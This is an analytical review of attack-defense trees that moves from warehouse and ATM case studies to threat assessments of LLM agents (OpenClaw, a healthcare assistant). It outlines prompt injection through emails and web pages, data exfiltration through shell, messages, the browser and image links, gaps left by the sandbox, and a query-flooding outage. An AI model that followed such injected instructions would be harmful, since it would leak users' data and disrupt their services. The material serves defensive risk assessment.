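*Attribute Decoration of Attack–Defense Trees* (Bagnato, Kordy and colleagues, 2012) analyzes a goods management system already in operation. Radio tag readers at three loading docks register each item as it enters or leaves. The attacker's goal is denial of service, which means stopping the system from doing its job. The doctoral thesis *Attack–Defense Trees* (Schweitzer, 2013), by a member of the team, gives the fullest account.

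The tree had 79 nodes, 59 for attacks and 20 for defenses. The attacker could remove the tags, disable them, overload them, disable the readers, disable the computers behind the readers, or block communication. The team deliberately broke only removal and blocking down into detailed steps and kept the other four as single leaves, because real projects also run out of time. They also added a few absurd attacks, such as buying the warehouse, to provoke extreme values.

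Two people played the attacker and two the defender, and each pair rated its own side's nodes on nine attributes. Most attributes had three to five levels, and each rating came with a confidence from 1 to 5. Every node should therefore have received two ratings per attribute:

| Attribute | Nodes with both ratings (out of 79) |
|---|---|
| Difficulty | 73 |
| Special skill | 70 |
| Cost | 68 |
| Time | 67 |
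| Penalty if the attack fails | 55 |
| Probability of success | 32 |
| Detectability | 14 |
| Impact | 0 |
| Attacker's profit | 0 |

Of the 1,422 ratings requested, 436 (31%) were missing. Schweitzer gives 15.3%, which would be right if all four people had been asked to rate every node. Some ratings were missing because of how the attributes were defined. For example, the defenders tended to leave an attribute blank when its definition mentioned only the attacker. A nearly full column could also be useless, as with "special skill", which the two attackers interpreted differently.

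The team kept cost, difficulty and time and dropped the other six attributes, including probability of success. They needed 237 values for the remaining three. They set 188 of these by averaging the ratings, weighted by confidence. Of the other 49, eight had no rating, 24 had only one, and 17 had two that were far apart. The four raters settled these at a meeting that took two hours, one more than planned.

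Ten master's students later rated the leaves of the same tree on the same three attributes, after a more careful explanation of each. They still left 8.4% of the values blank. The average variance of their cost ratings was 0.33, compared with about 0.66 for random answers, so they agreed somewhat but far from completely.

According to the calculation, the cheapest and easiest attack was to disable the computers behind the readers, and the fastest was to disable the tags. The team had left both as single leaves without analyzing them further. The three root values therefore came from rough estimates, and the detailed work on fences, visitors and bribed employees had no effect on them. Schweitzer advises breaking every branch down to about the same level of detail.

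The calculation also assumed that every defense in the tree was in place, which Schweitzer calls safe because it never underestimates the attacker's cost. But a defender who hasn't bought all those defenses should worry more about overestimating that cost. The assumption is better suited to finding an attack that none of the defenses in the tree would stop.

The team's advice covers the whole process:

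- People with different kinds of knowledge should build the tree together and stop changing it before anyone assigns values.
- Each attribute needs a written definition and an absolute scale, because "high cost" means something different to a student and a millionaire.
- Raters should give values only to the leaves, and specialists should rate what they know. A janitor might rate the break-in steps and a psychologist the attempts to manipulate employees.
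- When ratings conflict, a meeting with a time limit should settle them.

The warehouse was also one of the case studies that led Kordy and colleagues to insist on exact questions. Fila and Wideł later followed the team's guidelines when building their tree of attacks on electricity meters.

### The cash machine

Fraile, Ford and colleagues (2016) built the tree in *Using attack-defense trees to analyze threats and countermeasures in an ATM* as a team of four. One member was an expert in financial security, another checked the tree's quality, and two academics who specialized in attack-defense trees structured it. They started with attack categories from European crime reports, such as card skimming, malware and explosives, and then added steps and countermeasures.

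Fraile and colleagues published only extracts of the tree, partly to keep the case anonymous, and did not give its total number of nodes. One branch, in which a criminal connects a device to the machine's internal electronics, covers 900 attacks. Numbers like this come from multiplying the alternatives for each step. For example, an attack with three required steps and ten ways to do each has 30 leaves but 1,000 combinations.

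Listing the combinations helped the team find a mistake. They had first put an AND gate at the root, because most attacks on cash machines involve both physical and digital steps. The list therefore included attacks in which a criminal used explosives and malware on the same machine, so they changed the gate to an OR.

The team had more trouble placing the defenses. A customer who notices that a card is missing can block it. Blocking doesn't prevent the theft, though it seems to belong under "steal card", and the team never found a good place for it. They also discussed at length several other countermeasures that limited the damage without stopping the attack. An agent's owner would have the same difficulty with a defense such as reversing a fraudulent payment.

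The published paper contains no calculations. In a longer version, Fraile and colleagues add one attribute, the probability that an attack occurs. The expert estimated it for every leaf, and the others checked the estimates. For card skimming, the criminal installs a skimmer with probability 0.85 and clones the card with probability 1. Chip technology stops the attack with probability 0.2 and contactless use with probability 0.6, so at least one of them works with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68. The attack therefore occurs with probability 0.85 × 1 × 0.32 = 0.272. The team had estimated about 0.3 from historical data and industry surveys, and took the small difference as a sign that the model and its values were sound.

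This is one of the few attempts to check an attack tree's numbers against records, but it is a weak test. Fraile and colleagues don't say what period the probability covers. They also recommend revising the tree or its values whenever the two figures are far apart, which makes a match likely in the end. And very different leaf values can give the same result. The second column here uses invented values:

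| | Values in the study | Invented alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal installs a skimmer | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| Criminal clones the card | 1 | 1 |
| Chip technology stops the attack | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Contactless use stops the attack | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| Skimming occurs | 0.272 | 0.272 |
| Skimming occurs if the machine has no contactless function | 0.68 | 0.40 |

Both columns fit the historical figure equally well. But contactless use lowers the probability by 0.41 in one and by 0.13 in the other, so a bank deciding whether to pay for it would need to know which column is right.

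### What the projects can establish

Both projects show that a small team can draw an attack-defense tree of a real system. In the cash machine study, the tree for one machine in one shop took 34 person-days. The expert spent ten days collecting data and preparing documents, and then the four team members worked on the tree for six days. Fraile and colleagues say that much of the early time went into learning the method, and that trying out other defenses and values was much faster once the tree existed. They still warn that the initial investment may be too much for organizations that need something lighter.

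Neither project shows that a tree leads to better security, because neither team compared its results with those of a similar team that worked from a plain list or reported whether attacks became rarer afterward. Both teams also had help that the owner of a new agent may lack. Specialists in attack-defense trees took part in both projects, the warehouse team could draw on older attack trees of the same warehouse, and the cash machine team had years of crime reports.

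The survey *Beyond 2014* (Wideł, Audinot and colleagues, 2019) describes attack trees as successfully adopted by industry. Its examples include voting systems, the electricity sector, cash machines and radio-tagged goods. The last two are the projects described here, so they are stronger evidence that companies have tried the method with researchers' help than that they use it routinely.

The NCSC includes attack trees in its toolbox. Fraile and colleagues cite two other recommendations to use them for assessing threats, in a 2008 report from NATO's research organization and a 2013 guide from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes advice on software security. Other guidelines mention them only as an advanced or alternative method. These recommendations make it reasonable to suggest attack trees as a way to think through threats, but they are little evidence that a probability calculated at the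 root is accurate.

### Problems that keep coming back

Gadyatskaya and Trujillo-Rasua argue in *New Directions in Attack Tree Research* that theorists value large, complete trees because they support more analysis, while practitioners need trees that people can understand and discuss. One practitioner described an attack tree simply as a mind map. Fraile and colleagues found that trees beyond a certain size are hard to analyze or extend, especially for someone returning to them after a long break.

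Practitioners also lack precise guidelines for structuring trees, labeling nodes and handling repeated nodes. In the warehouse tree, the difficulty of "Enter through Door" depends on whether the door belongs to the warehouse, the office or the bathroom. The label is ambiguous even though it is short and has a verb and a noun, as Schweitzer recommends. Raters need to see the surrounding nodes to know which door is meant, and the table the warehouse team used made those nodes harder to see.

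No test can show that a hand-drawn tree is complete. Fraile and colleagues compared theirs with the categories in the crime reports, but this comparison can reveal a missing attack only if someone has already reported it. A tree based on a single incident can be even more misleading. Schweitzer drew one from a written account of an online auction fraud. The account described only one way to commit the fraud, so the tree had no OR gates among its attack steps and shared this limitation with a kill chain.

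Schweitzer advises people to stop changing a tree before they assign values, because a new branch may make estimates elsewhere wrong. This conflicts with keeping the tree up to date. If a company gives its agent a new tool, someone can add the branch in minutes, but the company may then have to review the existing values. Fraile and colleagues suggest keeping old versions of the tree so that people can trace why they made a decision. They would also like to use the bank's attack logs to check and extend the tree, which attack-defense trees don't yet support.

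Missing data was a problem in both projects. Fraile and colleagues found more data than they had expected, but it often covered a whole branch, such as card skimming, when the method needed values for the leaves. Schweitzer warns against putting a value on the branch directly, because people who did so in the warehouse study usually forgot the countermeasures. For example, they rated the cost of feeding the cameras a looped video as average, even though the guards in the tree made it impossible. Crime records do reflect countermeasures, since they count attacks that happened despite the defenses of the time, but they become outdated when the defenses change.

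### Reusing trees and generating them

Analysts can start from an existing tree. The ATREES project's *ADTree Macro Package for LaTeX* page offers several for download, including the warehouse tree, a more general tree of attacks on radio-tag systems, and one about stealing money from a bank account. Schweitzer recommends such templates because they save time, but notes that people who rely on them are less likely to find new attacks. Values are harder to reuse than branches because they depend more on the particular system, so Schweitzer suggests that a library store ranges.

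Software can also assemble attack trees from reusable pieces. *Streamlining Attack Tree Generation* (Pekaric, Frick and colleagues, 2024) describes a generator that reproduced an attack chain security experts had already verified. This is a useful first check, but reproducing one known chain doesn't show how many others the generator would miss.

A more ambitious approach is to generate the whole tree. Konsta, Spiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs*, explain that researchers are pursuing this because drawing trees by hand is tedious, especially for large enterprises. In one common method, the analyst describes the system, including who can enter which room or which program can read which file. Software then searches the description for ways to reach the attacker's goal and arranges them as a tree. When the system changes, the analyst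 updates the description and runs the software again. *Attack Tree Generation via Process Mining* (2025) applies techniques that reconstruct a process from recorded events, which could help with the kind of logs Fraile and colleagues wanted to use.

Gadyatskaya and Trujillo-Rasua complain that a program can generate a tree that satisfies the formal definition of an attack tree but is huge and incomprehensible. They call for methods that produce well-structured trees in natural language. Software has long generated attack graphs too, but *Graph models for Cybersecurity* reports that difficulties reviewers described in 2005, including how to handle large networks and obtain the necessary information, were still partly unsolved in 2023.

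The main advantage of generating attack trees from a system description is that researchers can prove that a method finds every attack the description allows. But the proof covers only what the description contains, so someone still has to record facts such as a cleaner having a key to the server room. An agent's tools and permissions are usually written down already, so that part of the description should be easier to produce than a model of a warehouse and its staff.

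## A personal agent assessed with three-level ratings: the OpenClaw study

An analyst can derive much of an agent's attack tree from its configuration, which records the agent's tools and permissions. *MATRA* (Van hamme and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper, does this by hand for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. The paper's method turns general threats, such as prompt injection, into a list of risks for a particular system. It rates everything as low, moderate or high, so it doesn't require probabilities.

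### The developer's assistant

The case study models an imagined deployment that follows OpenClaw's documented features and default settings. A developer runs a small online booking platform alone and instructs the agent over Telegram, for example to check the latest sign-ups or deploy a fix. The agent can run shell commands, control a browser, read and change files, send messages and keep long-term memories. An email plugin also lets it read and answer customers' messages.

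The agent can also query the production database, which holds customer details, bookings and invoices. The website, the payment system and a reporting dashboard all depend on this database. The database password is stored in a file in the agent's workspace, alongside the product's source code. OpenClaw can run some tools in a sandbox, a container isolated from the rest of the computer, but this is off by default and the developer has not turned it on.

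### From assets to attack routes

The method has four stages. First, the analyst diagrams the system's data flows and lists its assets. Second, they rate how bad it would be if someone read, altered or blocked each asset, and decide who might do so. Third, they build attack trees to rate how likely each of these harms is. Finally, they combine each harm's severity and likelihood into a risk score, both with and without extra controls.

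Van hamme and colleagues find seven assets and derive nine impact scenarios from them:

| Asset | What goes wrong | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| API credentials | Someone steals the keys | High |
| Messaging accounts | The agent sends unauthorized messages | High |
| Workspace files | Source code or secrets leak | High |
| Agent's memory | Someone plants false memories | Moderate |
| Agent application | A configuration change weakens its security | High |
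| Database | Heavy queries disrupt bookings and payments | High |
| Database | Customer data leaks | High |
| Database | Booking or invoice records become corrupted | High |
| Customers | The agent's messages trick them into giving up their credentials | High |

The customers count as an asset because they trust messages from the developer's accounts.

To identify who or what might cause these harms, the study adapts a list from NIST's *Special Publication 800-30*, the US standards institute's guide to risk assessment. A malicious customer has low capability but can simply email support. A competitor has moderate capability, and an opportunistic outsider falls between the two. The fourth source is an accident, in which the model makes a mistake without being attacked.

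Each tree splits an impact into two objectives that must both succeed. To steal data, an attacker has to manipulate the model and get the data out. To alter something, the attacker has to manipulate the model and have it carry out an unauthorized action. To cause an outage, the second objective is to use up resources. Below each objective are general techniques, and below those are vectors, the specific routes that this deployment offers. In outline, the tree for stealing customer data looks like this:

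```
Customer data leaks                                [AND]
|-- Model follows the attacker                     [OR]
|   |-- Direct injection (Telegram, email)
|   `-- Indirect injection (web pages, files)
`-- Data gets out                                  [OR]
    |-- Through a shell command
    |-- Through a message or an email
    |-- Through the browser
    `-- Through a link or image in the agent's reply
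```

Van hamme and colleagues count a customer's email as direct injection because the customer writes to the agent through a normal channel. Each tree includes only the attack routes that are possible in the deployment and relevant to the tree's impact, so the trees for altering data have no branches for extracting it. They say this keeps the trees realistic and avoids counting a risk twice.

The trees for accidents have the same structure as the trees for attacks, with unexpected model behavior in place of manipulation. NIST suggests attack trees for adversaries and fault trees for other threats. Drawing them alike makes sense for an agent because the same write permission lets either an injected instruction or the model's own mistake cause damage. A developer who considered only attackers might spend the whole budget on screening incoming text, which would not prevent the model's own mistakes.

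### How the ratings combine

For an attacker, each vector gets two ratings. Capability fit compares the attacker's ability with the skill that the step requires. The fit is high if the attacker is at least as capable as the step demands, moderate if they fall one level short, and low if they fall two levels short. The other rating is the remaining chance of success, given the controls in place. A lookup table combines them into the vector's likelihood:

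| Capability fit | Low remaining chance | Moderate remaining chance | High remaining chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

Suppose a malicious customer with low capability attempts a step that requires moderate skill, and nothing blocks the attempt. The fit is moderate and the remaining chance is high, so the likelihood is high.

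An objective takes the highest likelihood rating among its vectors, because the attacker can choose the easiest one. The impact takes the lowest rating among its objectives, because the attacker needs both. This reverses the skill calculation, with high likelihood in place of low skill, so an injection that serves several branches doesn't distort the result.

Accidents have no attacker to assess, so the analyst rates how likely the mistake is, and the vector's likelihood can't be higher than that rating. The study gives model error a moderate rating with no control that reduces it, so the vector's likelihood stays moderate. The same pair of ratings would produce a high likelihood for an attacker.

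The risk score multiplies likelihood by impact, with low counting as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3. A high likelihood and a high impact give 9, which the study labels "very high". A score of 6 is high, and scores of 3 and 4 are moderate.

### Three scenarios with and without controls

Van hamme and colleagues work through three of the nine scenarios in detail, all involving the database:

| Scenario | No added controls | Container sandbox | Controls chosen for the scenario |
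|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer data | 9 | 9 | 3, with limits on recipients and cleaning of the agent's output |
| Disruption of bookings and payments | 9 | 9 | 3, with limits on queries |
| Accidental corruption of records | 6 | 6 | 3, with read-only access |

In the disruption scenario, a competitor plants an instruction in a web page that the developer asks the agent to research. The agent then sends the database a query so demanding that the booking platform stops working for everyone. The sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the agent needs access to the database to do its job. However, the database can cut off long-running queries, reject those estimated to use too many resources and limit the number of connections. These limits don't make the injection less likely, but they reduce the rating of the second objective to low.

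The accident starts when the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid command but leaves out the condition that the bookings must be unpaid, so it cancels the paid ones too. Customers receive cancellation notices, and the payment system tries to refund completed transactions.

A read-only database role would prevent this by blocking all changes, including the one the developer asked for. Van hamme and colleagues list an alternative: the agent prepares the change and a person confirms it before it becomes permanent. The agent can then still do its job, but the protection depends on the developer noticing the missing condition. The score measures only risk reduction, so a developer comparing controls by score would have no reason to prefer the one that still lets the agent cancel bookings.

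### What the sandbox leaves open

Turning on the container leaves the score for data theft at 9, and the tree shows why. This is the most useful result in the study, because a developer worried about an agent with shell access might well turn on the container and consider the problem solved.

OpenClaw's shell and file tools run inside the container. The messaging tool runs on the developer's computer, in the gateway, which is the process that connects the chat apps, the model and the tools. The study places the browser on that computer too. An attacker who can no longer send the data out with a shell command can therefore have the agent email it or submit it through the browser. The agent can also put the data into the address of an image in its Telegram reply, and the app loads the image without a click.

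*Sandboxing*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, confirms most of this. The gateway always stays outside the container. The container has no network connection by default, which closes the shell route. But the agent in the case study uses the shell to query the database. If the database is outside the container, the developer has to open a connection to it, and the shell route would reopen if that connection allows access to anything else. The page also describes an optional container for the browser, which would protect the developer's computer, but a browser with internet access can still send data to a website.

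An analyst could reach this conclusion without probabilities by marking each route as open or closed, as in Schneier's example of the safe. Even the three-level ratings add little here. The analyst mainly has to record which tool runs where, and a reader can check that record against the documentation without trusting anyone's judgment about attackers.

The tree also shows which routes out the developer still has to restrict. The score falls to 3 only if every route out has a low rating. Limits on recipients address messages and email, and cleaning the output addresses links and images in replies. The shell route still needs the sandbox, and the browser needs its own restriction.

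### What a fall from 9 to 3 means

Van hamme and colleagues describe their case study as quantifying how controls reduce risk, but the size of the reduction depends on the numbers chosen for the three levels. The study uses 1, 2 and 3, so the score for data theft falls from 9 to 3, a reduction of two thirds. With 1, 10 and 100, the same ratings would take it from 10,000 to 100, a reduction of 99%.

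Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that levels like these only rank things. Multiplying them has no defined meaning, because the numbers are placeholders for labels. NIST calls such scales semi-quantitative and says that their values don't keep their meaning in other contexts. The values therefore can't be compared with the price of a control. If recipient limits cost the developer $2,000 of work, the tree can't show whether cutting risk by six points is worth the money.

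Krisper gives an example in which a risk matrix even ranks two risks in the wrong order. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. A US military standard arguably puts both in its highest frequency class, and it rates the second as the higher risk because each spill is larger. But the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

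The order of MATRA's scores can also depend on the numbers assigned to the ratings. An event with high likelihood and low impact scores 3 × 1 = 3, below the 4 for an event rated moderate on both. If high counted as 5 instead of 3, the first event would score 5 and rank higher. The three worked scenarios avoid this problem because they all have a high impact rating. Their scores are the likelihood ratings multiplied by three, so their order is as reliable as those ratings. But when eight of nine scenarios have the same impact rating, that rating does little to show which of them to deal with first.

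The risk score of 6 for accidental corruption also conflicts with the study's asset table, where Van hamme and colleagues rate the impact of database corruption as high if an attacker causes it but only moderate if it is accidental. The score uses the high rating. With the moderate rating, it would be 4 without controls and 2 with read-only access, so a developer who fixes only the risks rated "high" would not address this scenario.

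Krisper wants to replace such matrices with ranges and probabilities, and belongs to a group that is developing a quantitative attack-tree tool called RISKEE. Ranges and probabilities would give the scores a meaning outside the assessment, provided someone has the data. NIST warns that a quantitative assessment loses much of its rigor when it contains subjective judgments, so replacing "moderate" with a guess of 0.3 wouldn't help much.

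### Several routes at once

Taking the highest rating within an objective ignores the number of routes to it. Suppose an attack must achieve two objectives, "moderate" means a probability of 0.3, and all the routes are independent. With one moderate route to each objective, the attack succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. With five moderate routes to each and an attacker who tries them all, the probability rises to about 0.69, but the rule returns "moderate" in both cases.

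The rule is therefore optimistic within an objective, while taking the lowest rating across objectives is cautious. Injection routes add up less than in the example because they share one model, but there is less reason to expect the same of the routes for getting data out.

This hardly matters for data theft in the default deployment, where the likelihood is already at the top of the scale. Once the controls are in place, however, several routes that are each correctly rated "low" may together give the attacker a fair chance, so the score of 3 is less certain than the 9.

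### Ratings without a test

The ratings are expert judgments about a modeled system, and nobody checked them by attacking an agent. Other experts rate some of the risks differently. OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), a draft threat model by the software's community, assigns a medium remaining risk to attacks that make the agent send out sensitive data in a message, because OpenClaw restricts outgoing messages. In the MATRA study, messages are among the routes that keep the likelihood of data theft high after sandboxing. The two ratings don't measure exactly the same thing, but a developer could reasonably adopt either. If all the remaining routes were rated moderately likely, the sandbox would lower the risk score for data theft to 6.

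The draft gives two threats, credential theft by a malicious add-on and execution of unauthorized commands, a medium likelihood and a critical impact, yet it labels the overall risk of one "critical" and the other "high". MATRA prevents this inconsistency with fixed lookup tables, which give the same overall risk to any two threats with the same likelihood and impact. NIST also recommends such tables, along with a written reason for each rating, because without clear definitions different experts can reach very different results.

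Some conclusions depend on a rating that looks minor. With the query limits, for example, the score depends on how much skill it takes to arrange the heavy query. If it takes only moderate skill, a moderately capable competitor has a high fit. The lookup table then gives a moderate likelihood even when the remaining chance is low, and the score is 6. The score falls to 3 only if the step is rated as requiring high skill, which is debatable when the agent itself writes the query. Against an attacker of high capability, no control can bring the likelihood of any route below moderate. The developer would have to remove the route from the tree, for instance by taking the tool away.

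The "moderate" likelihood rating for a model error is also hard to interpret, because the study's ratings don't specify a period. NIST wants every likelihood to refer to a stated one, such as a year. If one in 1,000 database changes by the agent goes badly wrong, a developer who asks for one change a month has about a 1% chance of an accident within a year, while one whose agent makes 1,000 changes a year has a 63% chance.

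The high rating for injection needs less support because it follows the advice of Schneier and his colleagues to assume that injection will succeed. The comparison between controls then depends on the second objective, where facts about the configuration matter more.

Tests could check the two objectives separately. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) does something close to this on a live OpenClaw, measuring how often the agent accepts an injection and how often it then carries out the harmful action. *LivePI* (2026), which uses live email and chat accounts, counts an attack as successful only if the injected text affected what the agent did and the attacker reached the goal. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) found that attacks succeeded less often in their later stages, such as getting data out, than in the early ones. A scale on which both objectives start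 at "high" cannot show that difference.

Even accurate ratings wouldn't show that the method leads to better choices. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found little rigorous research on whether risk matrices improve decisions. The OpenClaw study doesn't compare its controls with those a developer would have chosen from a plain checklist.

### Attacks that don't go through the model

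Every attack in the study starts by manipulating the model, but real attackers can also get in by other means. MITRE (2026) investigated four OpenClaw incidents and demonstrations from January and February 2026. In one, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the internet and could read the credentials for connected services from a configuration file. In another, a flaw in OpenClaw's own software let an attacker take over a user's computer after the user clicked a single malicious link. Neither reading the credentials nor taking over the computer required the model to follow an injected instruction.

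Flaws of this kind are common. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) classifies 470 security advisories about the software. The developer in the case study may not be exposed to all of them, and by default OpenClaw accepts connections only from the same computer. But the split into two objectives leaves no obvious place for software flaws, so an analyst who follows it closely may never consider them.

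The nine scenarios also omit tampering with the workspace files, which include the source code and deployment scripts. The study's impact table rates the impact of such tampering as high, but the only scenario involving these files is a leak. An attacker who changed the code could affect every customer the next time the developer deployed it, and neither read-only database access nor limits on recipients would stop that.

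MATRA starts from the assets and works toward the attacks. NIST warns that an analyst who uses only one starting point can miss some risks, and suggests adding a second. For OpenClaw, the analyst could work out where each of MITRE's four cases and each advisory belongs in the trees. The exposed control interface would need a new branch for stealing the API keys, in addition to the branch that goes through the model.

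## A healthcare assistant assessed with CVSS scores

Attackers can also reach an agent through stolen passwords and ordinary software flaws, which had no obvious place in the OpenClaw trees. Nagaraja and Bahsi include them in two March 2026 studies of the same modeled healthcare assistant. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) rates likelihood and impact on five-point scales. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) instead takes the leaf values from public records of known software flaws.

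Patients and clinicians type questions into the assistant's web application. An orchestrator, the agent part of the system, plans the work, looks up health records, calls outside tools such as translators and medical knowledge bases, and sends prompts to the language model. The attacker has three possible goals, each with its own tree: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and cutting off access to the records. The assistant exists only as a design, so nobody tested the attacks on it.

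### Five-point ratings

Nagaraja and Bahsi rate likelihood from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain), according to how much clinical knowledge and technical skill an attack takes. Impact goes from 1, for a nuisance without clinical harm, to 5, for life-threatening harm or a system-wide failure. When several paths lead to the same harm, the most plausible one determines the likelihood. They report results only for the first goal:

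| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication recommendations | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorized procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's data affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Multiplying ranks can put risks in the wrong order, but not here, because each risk is rated at least as high on both scales as the one below it. Any numbers that increase with the levels would give the same order.

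The ratings are easier to dispute. An unauthorized procedure usually takes both a prompt injection, whose likelihood Nagaraja and Bahsi rate 4, and tampering with the orchestrator. They rate the tampering 2 for an attacker who doesn't know the clinical workflow and 3 for an insider, and they settle on 3 for the two steps together. If the hardest step determines the likelihood, an outsider's attack should be rated 2. That would lower the risk's score to 8 and put it last. Nagaraja and Bahsi leave it to future work to have healthcare and security experts check the ratings.

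### CVSS ratings on the leaves

In the CVSS study, each leaf gets an exploitability score:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

| Factor | Question | Weights in version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AV, attack vector | Where does the attacker have to be? | Anywhere on the network 0.85, nearby network 0.62, local access 0.55, physical contact 0.2 |
| AC, attack complexity | Does the attack depend on special conditions? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
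| PR, privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, ordinary user 0.62, administrator 0.27 |
| UI, user interaction | Does someone else have to do something? | No 0.85, yes 0.62 |

A higher score means an easier attack. The maximum is 3.89, for an attack over the network that needs no special conditions, no account and no help from a victim. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume throughout that the damage stays within one security domain, and the weights for privileges apply to that case.

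To rate a leaf, they look for a similar flaw in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The flaw must involve the same technique, put the attacker in a comparable position, and have published CVSS 3.1 ratings. If several flaws fit, they use the one that is easiest to exploit. For attacks on language models that have no match in the list, they adapt the ratings of a comparable flaw, such as a failure to keep users' cached data apart, and record their reasons.

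As in the OpenClaw study, an OR gate takes the highest score among its children and an AND gate takes the lowest. Every complete path is a sequential AND with two steps. The attacker first meets a precondition, such as hijacking a user's account, and then executes the attack. The path gets the lower of the two steps' scores.

Before comparing them, Nagaraja and Bahsi replace the execution step's attack complexity with the rating that most of the preconditions have, using high if there is a tie. They reason that an attacker with an unreliable foothold will find the next step harder too.

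A hijacked account can lead to a leaked record or a wrong treatment, so its branch can appear in the trees for both. The branch can have the same score in each tree because impact enters the calculation only at the root.

### The prompt injection path

For the goal of interfering with medical procedures, Nagaraja and Bahsi list five ways for an attacker to gain control of what reaches the model. All five work over the network:

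| Precondition | Complexity | Privileges | User has to act | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack a user's account | Low | Ordinary user | No | 2.84 |
| Hijack a user's computer | Low | None | No | 3.89 |
| Be a malicious user | Low | Ordinary user | No | 2.84 |
| Steal an API key | Low | Ordinary user | Yes | 2.07 |
| Intercept the web session | High | None | No | 2.22 |

The OR gate takes the hijacked computer's score of 3.89. Four of the five preconditions have low complexity, so the injection step is also assigned low complexity. Direct and indirect injection then both score 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89, and so does the whole path.

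For this goal, Nagaraja and Bahsi assume high damage to integrity, meaning that the attacker corrupts the medical advice, and none to confidentiality or availability. CVSS gives high damage a weight of 0.56, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60. Exploitability and impact add up to slightly less than 7.5. CVSS rounds up to the next tenth, so the path scores 7.5, which counts as "high".

### Why most paths score 7.5

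Thirteen of the 15 attack branches in the three trees score 7.5. The exceptions are intercepting a web session, at 5.9, and flooding the assistant with prompts, at 6.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that they chose high-impact attacks on a system reachable over the network, assumed no defenses, and rated each goal as causing high damage of exactly one kind.

Under these assumptions, 7.5 is also the highest possible score, because exploitability can't exceed 3.89 and the impact is 3.60 for every goal. A branch reaches this maximum if it has one easy precondition and one easy way to execute the attack, even if it also has many harder ones. The fixed impact also means that a wrong treatment, a leaked record and an outage count as equally bad.

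The five-point ratings in the earlier study distinguish between some attacks that have the same exploitability score in the CVSS study. Prompt injection has a likelihood of 4, while orchestration errors and model tampering have 2 to 3, but all three have a CVSS exploitability of 3.89. The order of the attacks also differs, although the same two researchers assessed the same system in both studies. Intercepting a web session has a likelihood of 3 in the earlier study, which makes it more likely for an outsider than tampering with the orchestrator or the model. In the CVSS study, it is the hardest of the five attacks on medical procedures.

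Nagaraja and Bahsi say that equal scores don't make two risks equivalent, and that the change in exploitability after adding defenses matters more than the absolute score. They also say the trees themselves show an engineer where the weaknesses are. For example, an engineer can see without any scores that weak authentication is among the preconditions for ten of the 15 branches, spread over all three goals. In the tree for outages, however, fixing authentication alone would leave every branch's score unchanged, because the attacker can get in just as easily through input channels with no traffic limits.

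### Four defense packages

In this method, a defense works by changing one or more of the four ratings. For example, strong multi-factor login raises the privileges that an account hijacker needs from ordinary user to administrator. Nagaraja and Bahsi compare four packages chosen in advance for the prompt injection path, without the exact optimization that other researchers use:

| Package | Preconditions | Injection | Path | Score | Cost levels |
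|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defenses | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect users' computers | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Put guardrails on prompts | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all preconditions and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Protecting computers helps only a little, because the attacker can hijack an account instead. Hardening all five preconditions also makes most of them highly complex for an attacker to achieve, which lowers the injection score from 3.89 to 2.22 even without guardrails.

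Human approval lowers the injection score further, from 2.22 to 1.62. But the path uses the lower of its two scores, and the preconditions already score 1.62, so the result stays at 5.3. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this an advantage because it helps an organization avoid adding controls that duplicate the same reduction. They still recommend approval as a last resort for high-impact actions.

A calculation with probabilities could give a different answer. Suppose the hardened preconditions stop 90% of attackers, and a reviewer rejects 80% of the harmful actions that the rest attempt. Then 10% of attacks succeed without the reviewer and 2% with it. Taking the lower score can't show this benefit because it ignores every step except the hardest.

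Monitoring doesn't change any of the four ratings, so it never changes the score. Nagaraja and Bahsi reason that alerts, logs and audits help after an attack has begun but don't make a single successful attack harder, and they discuss such measures separately. Leaving the score unchanged is consistent with CVSS, but an organization that chose defenses by score would never buy monitoring, even if an alert would stop an attacker who needs 50 attempts.

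The rule is also hard to apply consistently. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat short-lived session tokens as raising attack complexity because such tokens leave the attacker less time. Changing the API keys frequently also leaves the attacker less time, but they treat it as having no effect on the score.

### Costs that don't add up

The cost levels run from 1 for a minor configuration change to 4 for an organization-wide program. They reflect engineering effort, new infrastructure, the work of running the defense, and disruption to users. Nagaraja and Bahsi describe the levels as a ranking that each organization can match to its own budget, and don't convert them to money.

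The cost ranking works for single defenses but not for packages. Hardening all the preconditions includes protecting users' computers and five other measures, so it must cost more than protecting the computers alone. But the package has levels 2–3 in the table and the single measure has level 3, because the range only lists the levels of the individual defenses. These levels are not enough to determine which defenses reduce exploitability most per unit of cost, which is one of the study's research questions.

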